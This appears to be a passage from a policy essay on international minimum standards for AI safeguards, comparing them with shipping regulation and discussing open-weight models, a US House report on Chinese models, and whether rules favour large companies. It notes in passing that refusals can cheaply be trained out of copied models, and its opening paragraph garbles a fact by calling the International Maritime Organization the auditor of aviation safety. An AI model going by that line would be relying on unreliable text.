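In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed a new international organisation that would set standards for AI oversight and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met them. Each government, rather than the organisation, would inspect companies. The proposal borrows from the International Maritime Organization, the body that audits countries' aviation safety, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

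Certification would matter because certified countries could ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. A country that tried to attract AI companies with weak rules would then be offering them a base without access to the best markets. The IMO's audits lack this kind of penalty, so a weak flag state can fail one and keep registering ships.

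Three years later, governments are discussing a much weaker arrangement, an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Monitoring could produce the information that certification would need, but it wouldn't close any market. The United States, home to most of the leading providers, has opposed international rules on the grounds that they would hold back innovation. The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make an agreement easier, Uuk reports.

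A minimum for AI safeguards may not need American consent at the start. Britain extended its load-line rules to foreign ships in its ports in 1906, more than 20 years before the first load-line treaty, and other countries adjusted because they wanted to trade there. The EU could do the same if its market is valuable enough that providers would rather comply than leave. But it is in a weaker position than Britain was, because it doesn't dominate the industry it wants to regulate.

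Trade limits also suit goods better than software. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they would struggle to tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified model to design a shipment of shoes.

### Models that never have to dock

Ports can hold ships to a minimum standard because ships must stop somewhere to load and unload. A provider that runs its own model offers a similar point of control, since customers' requests pass through its computers and a government can order it to stop serving a country. Once someone has copied an open-weight model, they can run it without the provider or its computers. The Commission could order a developer to recall the model, but the copies would keep working.

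Most people who alter such a model would also escape the duties the Act places on model providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws would still apply to what people did with the altered model.

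A report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees shows how far ordinary businesses already rely on these models. American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to an account in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years.

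These companies' moves show that American customers can switch without much trouble to a model whose developer did not sign the White House accord. They are not evidence that customers seek out loose safeguards, because the companies seem to have moved for price and convenience. If a minimum standard made the signatories' models more expensive or more annoying to use, more customers would presumably switch. Some of them would have no wish to cause harm but would lose the standard's protection anyway.

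The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Both measures sort models by country, not safeguards. They would allow an American open-weight model with its refusals trained away and exclude a Chinese one trained without dangerous material.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that many customers rent from cloud companies, so a government could still require those companies to screen what the models produce. Screening would reach businesses that want reliable service but miss the few determined users who run models on their own machines, and those users matter most for severe harm. Kahn notes that Altman has warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models, though OpenAI competes with such models for customers.

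The other opportunity to enforce a minimum comes before release, while the developer still controls the only copy of the model. A rule could require developers to test the model then, or to leave certain knowledge out of its training data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks. The rule would have to bind developers in every country that produces strong models, because a model released in one country can be used worldwide. The risk from a single lax shipping register is more limited, since it endangers only the coasts its own ships pass.

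### Whether minimum rules protect the largest companies

Critics argue that common rules help the companies already in the lead. Audits, tests and legal advice cost a large provider about as much as a small one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million spends 25%. Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that a uniform moderation policy could also concentrate the market, because it stops providers of weaker models from competing by refusing fewer requests.

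The accord's origins give the critics some support. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed it and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Companies have abused standards before. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the plastics maker's award of damages stand. Trout's plan for one insurer owned by a few large developers would need protection against its owners using it to shut out competitors.

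Defenders reply that the law can exempt small companies. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the EU keeps its strictest ones for the most advanced models. Many safety rules in shipping treaties similarly exempt cargo ships under 500 gross tons. But an exemption can miss a small company whose model is dangerous, and there could be many such companies because open-weight models are cheap to copy and alter. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover more of them than one based on revenue, but it would bring back some of the cost for startups.

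Shipping also offers some evidence that a minimum needn't keep new competitors out. New registries kept opening after the safety treaties took hold, and some grew quickly, partly because joining a treaty required little of a country whose ships already complied. The same could be true of AI if governments published the tests and paid for part of the inspection.

The strength of the objection depends on what the minimum covers. If a rule fixed the level of every violence filter, small providers would lose one of the few ways they can win customers from providers with better models, and novelists would lose the looser settings they need. A rule against sexual images of children or instructions for mass-casualty weapons would cost providers hardly any legitimate business, so the largest companies would gain little from it beyond being better able to afford the paperwork.
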